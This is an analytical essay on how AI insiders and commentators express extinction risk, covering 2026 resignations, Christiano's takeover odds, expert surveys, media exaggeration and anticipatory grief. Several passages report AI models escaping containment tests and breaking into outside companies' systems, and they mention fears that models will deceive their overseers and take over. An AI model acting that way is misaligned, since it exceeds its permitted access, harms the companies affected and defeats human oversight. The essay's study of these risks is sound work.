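Mrinank Sharma, who worked on safeguards at Anthropic, announced on 9 February 2026 that he was leaving and posted his letter to colleagues. In it he warned that "the world is in peril" from a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one. He gave no odds and did not predict extinction. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) noted that he was leaving partly to write poetry, and he ended the letter with a poem by William Stafford. The letter is a farewell to his colleagues rather than to humanity, but of all the statements from inside the AI companies in 2026, it comes closest in tone to the sadness of 2023.

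Jacob Coxon's thread of 8 September, by contrast, was mostly about what the AI companies were doing. Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In seven posts on X, he wrote that the companies were racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He predicted superhuman systems that could "hack anything" and acquire real power. He wrote that staff at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, while staff at Anthropic understood it well but raced anyway because they trusted no rival to be as careful. He thought the remedy might include a temporary ban on making models more capable.

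In the post that drew the most attention, Coxon wrote that the builders of AI believe it could kill everyone. He added that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he hears "the same people express fear privately". This is a second-hand report of feeling, offered as evidence about the odds, so it doesn't fit neatly into any of the four kinds of utterance. Coxon gave no probability of his own. He came closest to the emotional side of his own decision when he urged other researchers to "consider what the next few years will actually feel like" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*).

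He also disliked the words people used to describe him. "The word doom is kind of silly," he told Axios in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. He said he had left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from "juicing up" the company's valuation. Giving up shares in a company close to a huge stock market flotation is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but little evidence that he was right. He still held shares in OpenAI, so he kept a financial interest in the industry. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but worried about what the pressure to race would do later. Critics made other charges against him, which bear on whether such statements should be read as testimony or as attempts to apply pressure.

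### What his colleagues confirmed

Two of Coxon's former colleagues backed him within hours. Hubinger, who supplied the figure of more than 10 percent, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team there, gave no number. Stressing that he wrote in a personal capacity, he said that extinction or something similarly bad "could happen in the next few years", and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Axios. A third researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

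Their chief executive, Amodei, told CNN on 13 September, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." The software blogger paddo (2026) pointed out in *I Agree With Jacob* that Amodei agreed only with the diagnosis. The day before he spoke to CNN, Amodei had published an essay on slowing the pace of AI, in which he wrote that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

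All this supports Coxon's claim that people inside the companies are afraid. In August, a month before he spoke, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quoted a source who described "a lot of real concern internally" among researchers. The concern followed an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Coxon's claim about softening has less support. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders, had signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Amodei had already publicly put the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent. Coxon himself told Axios that serious leaders in the industry are "on record" about the potential for extinction.

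He may still be right that executives describe the danger more mildly in the press than at work. A chief executive could calmly give a figure of 25 percent in public and then admit to a colleague that he is afraid. Outsiders can't check this because they see only the public statements. In these replies, Hubinger and Marks confirmed that their colleagues believe the danger is real, but not that executives hide how they feel.

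In November, staff at both companies expressed a more specific fear. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the companies. They said many employees no longer believed that the strongest unreleased models could be released safely, because those models had proved difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. One researcher expected that models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully", which would defeat many of the methods in use. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit first. OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could delay releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even when this was costly.

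The quoted employees were afraid of losing control of particular systems, but none gave odds of extinction or spoke of grief. Some had worked with those systems, which makes their fear better informed than most. The report is weaker evidence of how widespread that fear is, because two dozen people are a small part of the staff of two large companies, and a worried employee has more reason to talk to a journalist than a contented one.

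### Toronto and Dublin, November 2026

Paul Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto on the evenings of 9 to 11 November. He helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Wells (2026) quoted him at length in *Driverless*. Christiano opened with what he called his most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals of their own and "call the shots", and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

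Takeover in this sense is not the same as extinction, but Christiano thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during a takeover or soon afterwards. Even if they didn't, the takeover would end human self-determination. He put the chance of a takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible. He hoped the real risk was lower, because governments might step in.

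A week later, on a podcast, Christiano said the risk over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers race ahead without precautions. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he said he was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board. The two estimates are compatible. If the risk is 10 percent in the first year and about 25 percent in each of the next two, the chance of getting through all three is 0.9 × 0.75 × 0.75, or roughly half. Christiano had said in Toronto that much of the risk lay further out.

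Christiano also made the risk personal, saying that for most people in the room, "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident." He was comparing causes of death. Cancer, the leading cause in Canada, accounts for about a quarter of deaths there, so AI could be the most likely single cause of death for someone who will more likely than not die of something else. Christiano called the prospect "a terrible situation" and the past few months "extremely alarming". He did not speak as a mourner, and he asked his listeners to react immediately.

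Hinton was on stage with him. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), Hinton told the audience that he and his peers had assumed throughout their careers that it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people. He said he now thought that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knew how to control it. He compared humans supervising such a system to "asking a five-year-old child to supervise an extremely tough adult".

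By then Hinton had been giving short deadlines for weeks. After a closed meeting at the US Capitol on 16 September, he said there was perhaps a year left to set limits, according to *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* (Fourlis, 2026). In October he told the Guardian that people were "creating alien beings" and had only a couple of years to adapt. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had complained that all of Hinton's predictions were wrong, and Hinton replied in the same interview that he wasn't predicting anything specific. He estimates a 10 to 20 percent risk of human extinction from AI over the next few decades, and he said that nobody would board a bus with a 10 percent chance of crashing.

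Hinton went from Toronto to Dublin to address European leaders. Before the meeting he explained that he had been telling people to worry about something that might be ten years away, and was frightened when he then heard Christiano say it might happen within 18 months. Hinton's fear grew partly because an expert he trusts was afraid. That is a reasonable way to form a belief, but it means that treating the two men as independent witnesses to the short deadline counts some of the same evidence twice.

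### Why Coxon's thread travelled so far

| Who left, and when | Best-known words | Views on X |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | "the world is in peril" | about 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | "gambling with our lives" | over 100 million within days |

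By 13 September, Coxon's first post had 169 million views, 28 times as many as Leike's. X counts a view whenever a post appears on somebody's screen, so some reporters were wrong to write as if 169 million people had seen it. Seniority doesn't explain the gap, because Leike had led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence and was far better known in the field than Coxon.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, offered several explanations in Fortune. The main one is that the public had already turned against the industry for other reasons. Polls in February and March 2026 first found a majority opposed to data centres, and by September 77 percent of Americans in one survey were worried about data centres raising electricity prices. People who already resented AI companies would be readier to hear that they were dangerous. This is plausible, but it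 leaves much unexplained. Sharma posted his letter almost exactly when opinion shifted, and people can oppose data centres because of their electricity bills without thinking about human extinction.

Lichtenberg also drew on the idea of an "availability cascade", from the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep encountering it, and make it more plausible to others by repeating it. Such cascades can start almost by accident and can spread true claims as easily as false ones. The idea could apply equally well to any post that had taken off, so it doesn't explain why Coxon's did. But it is a reason not to treat the number of views as evidence that Coxon was more likely to be right than Sharma or Leike.

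The blogger paddo gives most of the credit to Coxon's colleagues. When earlier researchers left with a warning, people inside the company usually kept quiet, but this time they agreed in public, and one of them gave a number. Hubinger and Marks replied on the first night, which fits this explanation. Preparation may also have helped. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and three accounts that follow AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes.

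Both writers treat the three messages as nearly the same, which seems wrong. Leike complained about a company's priorities, in words that could describe a car maker. Sharma wrote about a world in crisis. Coxon was more specific. He wrote that the builders of AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that they play this down in the press. His warning also took less imagination than a warning about AI out of control had in February, because over the summer OpenAI and Anthropic had each admitted that their models had escaped from tests and entered real companies' systems.

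Nobody has tested any of these explanations, and three posts are too few to show which are right. The posts also don't show that mourning language makes warnings about AI go viral. The saddest one reached the fewest people, and the one that spread furthest contained neither grief nor a farewell.

### Who mourns and who gives odds

| Speaker | Setting | Odds stated | Kind of utterance |
|---|---|---|---|
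| Yudkowsky | Podcast and TIME, early 2023 | Extinction almost certain if companies continue | Odds, mourning language |
| Hinton | Interviews and talks, 2023 to 2026 | 10 to 20% for extinction in the coming decades | Odds, feeling |
| Bengio | BBC and blog, 2023 | None | Feeling |
| Hofstadter | Interview, 2023 | None | Feeling |
| Sharma | Letter, February 2026 | None | Farewell to colleagues |
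| Coxon | X, September 2026 | None, only "could" | Report of others' beliefs and fear |
| Hubinger | X, September 2026 | Over 10% for extinction within a decade | Odds |
| Marks | X, September 2026 | None, only "could" | Risk without a number |
| Christiano | Lectures and podcast, November 2026 | About 50% for takeover within three years at full speed | Odds |

Of these nine, only Yudkowsky claims that extinction is nearly certain, and only he speaks of humanity as if it were already dying. Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter have each described sadness of some kind, and Sharma's letter has a similar tone. These nine are known for speaking out, so the count doesn't measure how common grief or near-certainty is among AI researchers in general.

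In their statements of autumn 2026, Coxon, Hubinger, Marks and Christiano sound much less mournful than the scientists of 2023, though the dangers they describe are closer. One reason may be the setting. A journalist profiling an old scientist asks how he feels about his life's work, while a researcher posting on X or giving a public lecture chooses the subject. Coxon and Christiano were also asking for something specific, and people who want governments to act this year have little reason to dwell on grief. Or all four may grieve in private, as Yudkowsky said insiders did.

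Headlines can make these researchers sound more certain than they are. *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer* (Sanganee, 2026), a report in the Danish tabloid B.T. on Hinton's trip to Dublin, is the clearest case. Its headline translates as "Nobel-winning professor warns: AI will kill us in three years". Hinton had not predicted this. The three years came from Christiano, who had spoken of a high risk of takeover rather than certain death, and the article itself describes a scenario that could happen. Wells ran his account of the Toronto lectures under the line "AI will probably kill most of us", which he attributed to the second evening. On the first evening, Christiano had given about even odds of takeover and had called many deaths only "reasonably likely".

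Such headlines seem to be the exception. Of seventeen news and blog headlines about the statements of September to November 2026, only B.T.'s presents future extinction as a fact. *‘Godfather of AI’ warns humanity could be ‘toast’* (Burne, 2026), the Irish Examiner's report on the same Dublin meeting, kept Hinton's condition. The Associated Press even softened Coxon's statement that AI could "kill us all". In *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, Huamani (2026) wrote that some people in the field believe it could "threaten human life". The seventeen headlines aren't a random sample, so they can't show how common such headlines are in the press as a whole.

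Smaller distortions are more common. Christiano's "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" became "about 10%" in a headline, although on a logarithmic scale anything above roughly 3 percent is closer to 10 than to 1. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was "not clearly on track" to a plan, but The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* described the company as not on a path to finding one. Editors can also exaggerate feelings. Five hours after Mills reported that employees feared their models were too unsafe to release, Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified* (2026) retold her article and added horror and terror that none of her quoted sources had expressed.

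## Does the language match the odds?

A headline can make a warning sound more certain than the speaker meant, but speakers can also overstate their own certainty. A good witness sounds as certain as they are, and is no more certain than the evidence justifies. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent and announces "we are all going to die" is misreporting their own view. A person who is 99 percent sure of this on weak evidence can say it honestly, but is overconfident.

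### How far apart the odds are

The most widely quoted figure comes from AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 of them in October 2023. A random subset of 1,321 estimated the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median was 5 percent, the same as in 2022, and the mean was 16.2 percent because a minority gave much higher numbers. Three years later this is still the usual benchmark. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the same question to 241 AI models and compared their answers with it. The models learned from what people had written, so their figure isn't an independent opinion.

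Only 15 percent of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took part, so critics suspect that worried people were more likely to answer. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation didn't mention risk, and that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5 percent. This is good evidence that worried people didn't produce the result, but it also makes the result less useful as a guide to the danger, because people who had hardly considered the question gave the same median answer as everyone else.

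The estimates also change with how the question is asked. In the 2022 survey, as Nolan notes, the median rose from 5 to 10 percent when the question named loss of control as the cause. Extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction through AI in general, so these can't all have been settled estimates. In another experiment, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, the median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent among people who gave a percentage and about 1 in 15 million among people who gave a "1 in X" chance.

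The Forecasting Research Institute collected newer forecasts from AI experts in May and June 2026, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. It asked for the chance, by 2100, of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert gave 2 percent if AI progress stays slow until 2030, and 10 percent if it is rapid. Extinction alone must be less likely than such a catastrophe, though the question leaves out a takeover that kills few people.

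Individual estimates vary even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01 percent, for the AI scientist Yann LeCun, to above 95 percent for Yudkowsky and 99.9 percent for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and warns that these people define "doom" differently. It lists Paul Christiano's estimate as 46 percent, which in his own 2023 breakdown was the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance that most people die in that time at 20 percent.

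MIRI's staff didn't all seem to share Yudkowsky's near-certainty in 2021, when Rob Bensinger surveyed people who worked on long-term risks from AI. He asked how likely the future was to be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended, not how likely extinction was. The five respondents from MIRI answered 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 percent. Bensinger mentioned these answers a year later to show that MIRI's researchers didn't all put the chance of success below 5 percent, but he warned that five people might not represent the rest. One more answer of 96 would have moved the median from 70 to 83. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, Bensinger's report on the whole survey, pointed out that three earlier anonymous surveys had found notably lower odds on similar questions.

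| Who | Event | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI, at any time | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI experts, mid-2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people, by 2100 | Median 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid) |
| 59 leading figures in work on existential risk, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause, before 2100 | Median 25%, range 5 to 95% |
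| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans within a decade | Over 10% |
| Five people at MIRI, 2021 | A drastically worse future because AI doesn't do as intended | 66, 70, 70, 96, 98% |
| Yudkowsky | "Doom" | Over 95% |

Hubinger's figure shocked many people in September, but it isn't unusual. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38 percent of respondents to the 2023 survey gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Even among people who work on these risks full time, few think extinction is nearly certain. An advocate who says that experts expect everyone to die is therefore misreporting the experts, whatever the advocate believes.

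### What a listener learns from "we are all going to die"

Suppose a listener takes the sentence literally and concludes that extinction is 99 percent likely. The mistake depends on what the speaker really thinks.

| Speaker's real belief | Chance of survival on that belief | How much too high the listener's odds are |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 891 times |
| 50% | 50% | 99 times |
| 99% | 1% | No error |

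A speaker who thinks extinction is 10 percent likely puts the odds at 1 to 9, and a listener who thinks it is 99 percent likely puts them at 99 to 1, which is 891 times higher. The listener thinks humanity has a 1 percent chance of surviving when the speaker thinks the chance is 90 percent.

This matters most for private decisions. A 25-year-old who hears that the risk is 10 percent should still train for a career and save for old age, because they will probably live to need both. If the risk were 99 percent, they would have much less reason to do either. The difference matters less for governments, since a 10 percent chance that everyone dies would justify most of the precautions that a 99 percent chance would. An advocate who exaggerates the risk from 10 to 99 percent therefore gains fairly little in politics and can badly damage people's plans.

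It also makes the sentence less useful to people who mean it. If all three kinds of speaker use it equally often, a listener who can't tell them apart should settle on the average of their beliefs, 53 percent. That is far above the first speaker's estimate and far below the third's.

Yudkowsky does mean it, but only with his condition attached. Someone might put extinction at 99 percent if companies go on building more powerful AI, but see a 30 percent chance that governments will prevent it by stopping them. Their overall estimate should then be about 69 percent, so reporting the 99 percent without the "if" overstates it by 30 percentage points.

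### Can anyone be that sure?

Those who think extinction is nearly certain argue that humanity gets only one try at aligning AI, has no known method for doing so, and has nobody who can stop building it. People much less pessimistic than Yudkowsky accept much of this. Samuel Marks wrote that researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", Nolan reported. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter signed by AI employees, says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone down together.

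If survival needs several things to go right, the chance of failure rises quickly. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that someone finds a method in time, a 30 percent chance that it works on the first real attempt, and a 30 percent chance that everyone able to build superintelligence then uses it. Multiplied together, these give less than a 2 percent chance of survival. Someone who accepts those numbers isn't being melodramatic when they say we will probably all die.

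The best reply runs the same multiplication in the other direction. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps:

- People can build AI systems that plan and act with advanced skills (65 percent).
- They have strong incentives to do so (80 percent).
- Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive (40 percent).
- Some of the unsafe systems seek power in damaging ways (65 percent).
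- This grows until humanity permanently loses power (40 percent).
- The loss is an existential catastrophe (95 percent).

Each percentage assumes that the steps before it have happened, and the product is about 5 percent. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. Nate Soares objected that splitting the argument into steps biases the answer downwards. He has a point, because people tend to set the probability of each step a little too low, and the later steps look more likely once the early ones have happened. The same objection applies to the calculation that gave 2 percent, which leaves out other ways to survive, such as a treaty, or a smaller disaster that frightens governments into acting. Some forecasters in the 2026 panel expected warnings of this kind to lead to protective rules before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity.

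So multiplying the probabilities of separate steps can produce almost any figure, depending on whether survival or disaster is assumed to require many steps. It is more useful to ask how sure the speaker must be of the argument as a whole. Suppose extinction is certain if the argument is sound, and 10 percent likely if it has a flaw. To reach 99 percent overall, the speaker must be about 98.9 percent sure that there is no flaw. That is a lot of confidence to place in reasoning about machines that nobody has built, when researchers who know the same arguments, including Christiano and Hubinger, give much lower figures.

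Yudkowsky argues that mistakes about rocketry rarely help. This is a good reply to an engineer who hopes to be lucky, but a weaker reply to doubts about the argument itself. He may be wrong about how AI systems come to have goals or how quickly they improve, and the danger could then be larger or smaller than he thinks. Disagreement among experts doesn't settle the question either, since many of them earn their living by building AI. Still, the three premises justify speaking confidently about the danger more than about the outcome.

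### Do pessimists need better evidence?

In the discussion of "death with dignity", Bensinger argued against holding claims of a high p(doom) to much higher standards than claims of a low one, because both are factual claims and an ideal reasoner would examine them equally closely. He also worried that stricter rules for "concerning" views would lead people to censor themselves. The reader he was answering agreed, and said the real complaint was that Yudkowsky had announced an extreme probability without showing how he got there.

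Extreme optimists also need strong evidence if they are held to the same standard. Moving from an even chance of extinction to 99 percent is a shift of 6.6 bits in log odds, while moving to LeCun's figure of less than 0.01 percent is a shift of more than 13 bits in the other direction. He could say that an even chance is the wrong starting point because very few inventions have threatened to kill everyone. But he would then need to argue that superintelligence is like most other inventions, just as Yudkowsky needs to argue that it isn't.

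The objection to Bensinger is that some factual claims can hurt the people who hear them. A doctor needs no more evidence to believe that a patient is dying than to believe that the patient is well, but a careful doctor repeats the test before telling a patient that they are dying. By the same reasoning, an advocate who tells a crowd that their children won't grow up should check more carefully than one who tells colleagues that a method looks promising.

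This is right about announcements, but it applies to optimists too. Doctors who wrongly tell a patient that a tumour is harmless do at least as much damage, and an AI executive who wrongly reassures the public could help get everyone killed. The main difference is that a false alarm hurts anxious listeners now, while false comfort hurts people later, who may never learn of the mistake. People can therefore follow Bensinger's rule when deciding what to believe, and both sides can keep making announcements, with more care to give the number, the condition and the reasons.

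### Saying too little

Soares thinks the more common failure is understatement. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he accused many people who understand the danger, especially those working on policy in Washington, of being "too cowardly" in what they say. He thinks that when people act embarrassed to believe that AI will kill everyone, listeners treat the belief as embarrassing.

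Soares's main example is SB 1047, a Californian bill that would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had urged its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. After the governor vetoed the bill, one of the drafters concluded that it had been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded the opposite, because American politicians were discussing such rules in terms of competition with China and favours to big firms, which he took as a sign that the real message had not got through. He added that someone who truly expected everyone to die would hardly ask for annual reports, and that people can tell when something is "fishy". Soares admits that the veto fits both readings, but he is right that people can understate a belief as much by what they ask for as by what they say.

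He also cites the response to his book with Yudkowsky. They asked about seven national security professionals for an endorsement. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. This shows that blunt talk doesn't put off everyone with a serious reputation. It is weaker evidence about politicians, because none of the members of Congress who had praised the book in private would do so publicly.

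Soares explains in a footnote that by cowardice he means the content of what people say, not their tone, and he accepts that seeming arrogant can cause a backlash. One commenter in the online discussion agreed that speakers shouldn't sound ashamed, but thought it a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when the audience doesn't find it so. Given these limits, the case for courage doesn't favour claims of near-certainty. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent shows courage by saying so to people who would rather not hear it. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind did roughly this when he put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10 percent or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

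Vague wording is a milder kind of understatement. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quoted Christiano in September as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. Two months later he put the odds at a coin flip within three years if companies go as fast as they can. He may have grown more worried, but a listener in September could have taken "meaningful" to mean 1 percent or 50. The one-sentence statement of 2023 is vague on purpose. The Center for AI Safety explains in *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* that people can find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short text might help. People who put the risk at 1 percent or at 99 can all sign it honestly, which helped to gather signatures but keeps readers from learning how worried any of the signers are.

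### Forecasts with dates on them

Every extinction forecast that people have checked was wrong, because nobody would be left to check a correct one. This would be true whether the danger had been tiny or large. The failed forecasts do still show how people who felt confident went wrong.

Guy McPherson, a retired ecology professor from the University of Arizona, is the clearest case. He had expected oil shortages to bring permanent blackouts to cities from 2012, then turned to climate change. In November 2016 he told a New Zealand broadcaster that he couldn't imagine a human being left on Earth in ten years, and in 2018 he again predicted that there would be none by 2026. The ten years ended last month, and more than eight billion people are alive. Climate scientists had rejected his forecasts from the start, and one, Michael Tobis, called him a denialist of a different stripe. McPherson's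 failure shows that a scientist can be sincere, qualified and completely sure, and still be wrong about the end of the world. We can learn almost nothing from it about AI, where many leading researchers take the danger seriously, although few are nearly certain of extinction.

Jem Bendell, then a professor of sustainability leadership at the University of Cumbria, was more careful in his 2018 paper "Deep Adaptation", which called the collapse of society from climate change inevitable, catastrophe probable and extinction only possible. When a journal asked for major revisions, he published the paper himself instead. It reached hundreds of thousands of readers, many of whom were grateful that someone had put their fears into words. In 2020 Thomas Nicholas, Galen Hall and Colleen Schmidt, who shared his alarm about the climate, argued that he had misread the science on melting Arctic ice and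 methane, and that nothing in it made collapse inevitable. Bendell revised the paper that summer. He still concluded that collapse was inevitable, but made it clearer that this was his own view.

Bendell hadn't set a firm deadline, so his critics couldn't wait for one to pass. They had to examine the evidence, as anyone must with an undated claim that AI will kill everyone. The dispute also shows how easily a writer can say "inevitable" when the evidence supports "possible". It doesn't show that Bendell was wrong to worry, and because he never called extinction more than possible, it offers little evidence about forecasts of extinction itself.

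In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, written in mid-2025, a writer called Valentine suggested that if the AI situation still feels basically the same in 2028, people should stop and rethink their focus on doom. Valentine helped found the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation close to MIRI, and says he once used fear of the world's end "like an addictive drug". He compares his proposal to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share if it falls to a set price. Borrowing an image from a friend, he suspects that talk about AI may be like a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise in pitch for ever, and may keep growing more dire without arriving anywhere. He suggests that some people project old emotional pain onto a real problem, but admits that the theory is hard to disprove.

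The first reply objected that most people with short timelines expected the critical period to come between 2032 and 2037, so a quiet 2028 would hardly surprise them. Arithmetic supports this. If someone is 95 percent sure that AI will eventually kill everyone, and puts 20 of those percentage points before 2028, their figure should fall only to about 94 percent if everyone is still alive when 2028 begins. Valentine's condition also looks unlikely to apply, because models have since escaped from tests and broken into real companies. But his image is still a useful warning that people whose alarm rises with every piece of news, good or bad, aren't responding to evidence.

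Other forecasters made the opposite mistake and underestimated AI progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions about AI. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on other subjects, were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while the heads of AI companies expected slightly too much. Todd himself was more optimistic about progress than most, but he predicted that models would score only 32 percent on a hard mathematics test by the end of 2026. They had reached 94 percent by September.

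Todd scored forecasts of AI progress and revenue, not extinction. Someone can be right about how fast AI improves and still be wrong about whether it will kill people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looked at a group in which three-quarters gave more than a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. The group's median forecasts for tests of AI research skill in 2025 were mostly accurate. So people worried about extinction can forecast AI progress well over a single year, but these results don't show whether their worry is justified.

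Some forecasters give low odds of catastrophe because they expect slow progress, and Todd's result weakens that reason. In the 2026 expert panel, the median was 2 percent under slow progress and 10 percent under rapid progress. A fivefold increase is a good reason to sound more urgent, but 10 percent is still far from the certainty of "we are all going to die".

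## Can one mourn a loss that has not happened?

Few advocates think extinction from AI is nearly certain, yet some of them already grieve for humanity. Families of dying people often start grieving months or years before the death, and clinicians who have studied them know some of what early grief does and doesn't do for people.

### Grief at the bedside

The psychiatrist Erich Lindemann introduced the term "anticipatory grief" in 1944. He had noticed that some women with husbands at war worried so much about losing them that they went through all the phases of mourning while the men were still alive. One soldier came home to a wife who no longer loved him and wanted a divorce. Lindemann thought she had prepared for his death so thoroughly that she had let go of him.

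Clinicians now use the term "anticipatory grief" mainly for the families of terminally ill patients and the patients themselves. The psychologist Therese Rando noted in the 1980s that much of this grief concerns things people have already lost, such as a husband's ability to recognise his wife after he develops dementia, or the retirement a couple had planned. A 2016 review of research on caregivers found that those who grieved most severely before the death tended to do worse afterwards, although clinicians had once hoped that grieving early would make the death easier to bear. Early grief may not be the cause, since people who are very attached to the patient, or already depressed, may suffer more both before and after the death.

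The idea fits humanity only in part. Families grieve because a doctor who has seen many similar patients tells them what to expect, whereas nobody has seen AI cause a species' extinction. Families also outlive the patient, and some of their grief prepares them for life without that person. Human extinction would leave no one to prepare. People who grieve for humanity are more like the patient, who is about to lose everyone at once. But a dying patient can usually take comfort in the children, friends and unfinished work that will carry on, and extinction would take that comfort away.

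### Scheffler's two doomsdays

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has asked how much that comfort matters. In *The Afterlife*, lectures that became the book *Death and the Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) uses "afterlife" to mean other people living on after one's own death. He asked his audience to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die. He thinks hardly anyone would be indifferent, most would be horrified, and many would lose interest in what they were doing. Cancer researchers, for example, work on a cure even though it may not be found in their lifetimes, but they would have much less reason to continue if nobody would be around to benefit.

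Part of the horror comes from knowing that the asteroid would kill one's children and friends. To remove that part, Scheffler borrows a second case from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no baby has been born for more than twenty-five years. Nobody dies early, but humanity will die out. James imagined widespread apathy, even about sex and food, and Scheffler finds this believable. He admits that the youngest would have a practical worry, since nobody would look after them in old age, but he doubts that reliable robot carers would make everyone feel fine about humanity ending.

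Scheffler points out that everyone now alive will be dead before very long, yet no world leader has ever called a crisis meeting about it. People would treat the end of births as a catastrophe, even though it would shorten nobody's life. He concludes that, in some ways, the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival, because so much of what we do makes sense only as part of a history that continues. He thinks most people would also reject a drug that made them falsely believe humanity would survive, because they want their work to be worth doing and not just to feel that it is.

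The main objection is that this view makes the value of life depend on a future that can't last forever. A reviewer for Boston Review compares it to a Ponzi scheme. If people can live worthwhile lives only when others do so after them, the last generation can't live worthwhile lives. Then neither can the generation before it, and so on back to the first humans. Since humanity will end eventually, nobody's life would ever have been worthwhile, which is absurd. The reviewer argues that eating with friends, listening to music or raising children is good in itself, whatever happens later.

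Timmerman, in *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, adds the example of an artist carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. It will melt by dawn, and nobody will photograph it. If she learns halfway through carving it that humanity has become infertile, the same guests will still enjoy the same sculpture, so it is hard to see why her work has become less valuable.

These objections defeat the claim that nothing matters without a future. Scheffler doesn't go quite that far, since he expects friendship and relief from pain to keep their importance. His argument is strong for cancer research but much weaker for dinner. His cases also assume that extinction is certain. If the risk were 10 percent, the cancer researchers would still have about nine-tenths of their original reason to carry on.

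### "We will not be missed"

Shortly before the pandemic, Jonathan Lear, a philosopher and psychoanalyst at the University of Chicago, went to a lecture on climate change. He recalled in an essay for The Point that a young academic stood up during the discussion, said "Let me tell you something: we will not be missed!" and sat down. The audience laughed. Lear came back to the moment in *Imagining the End* (2022), his book about mourning.

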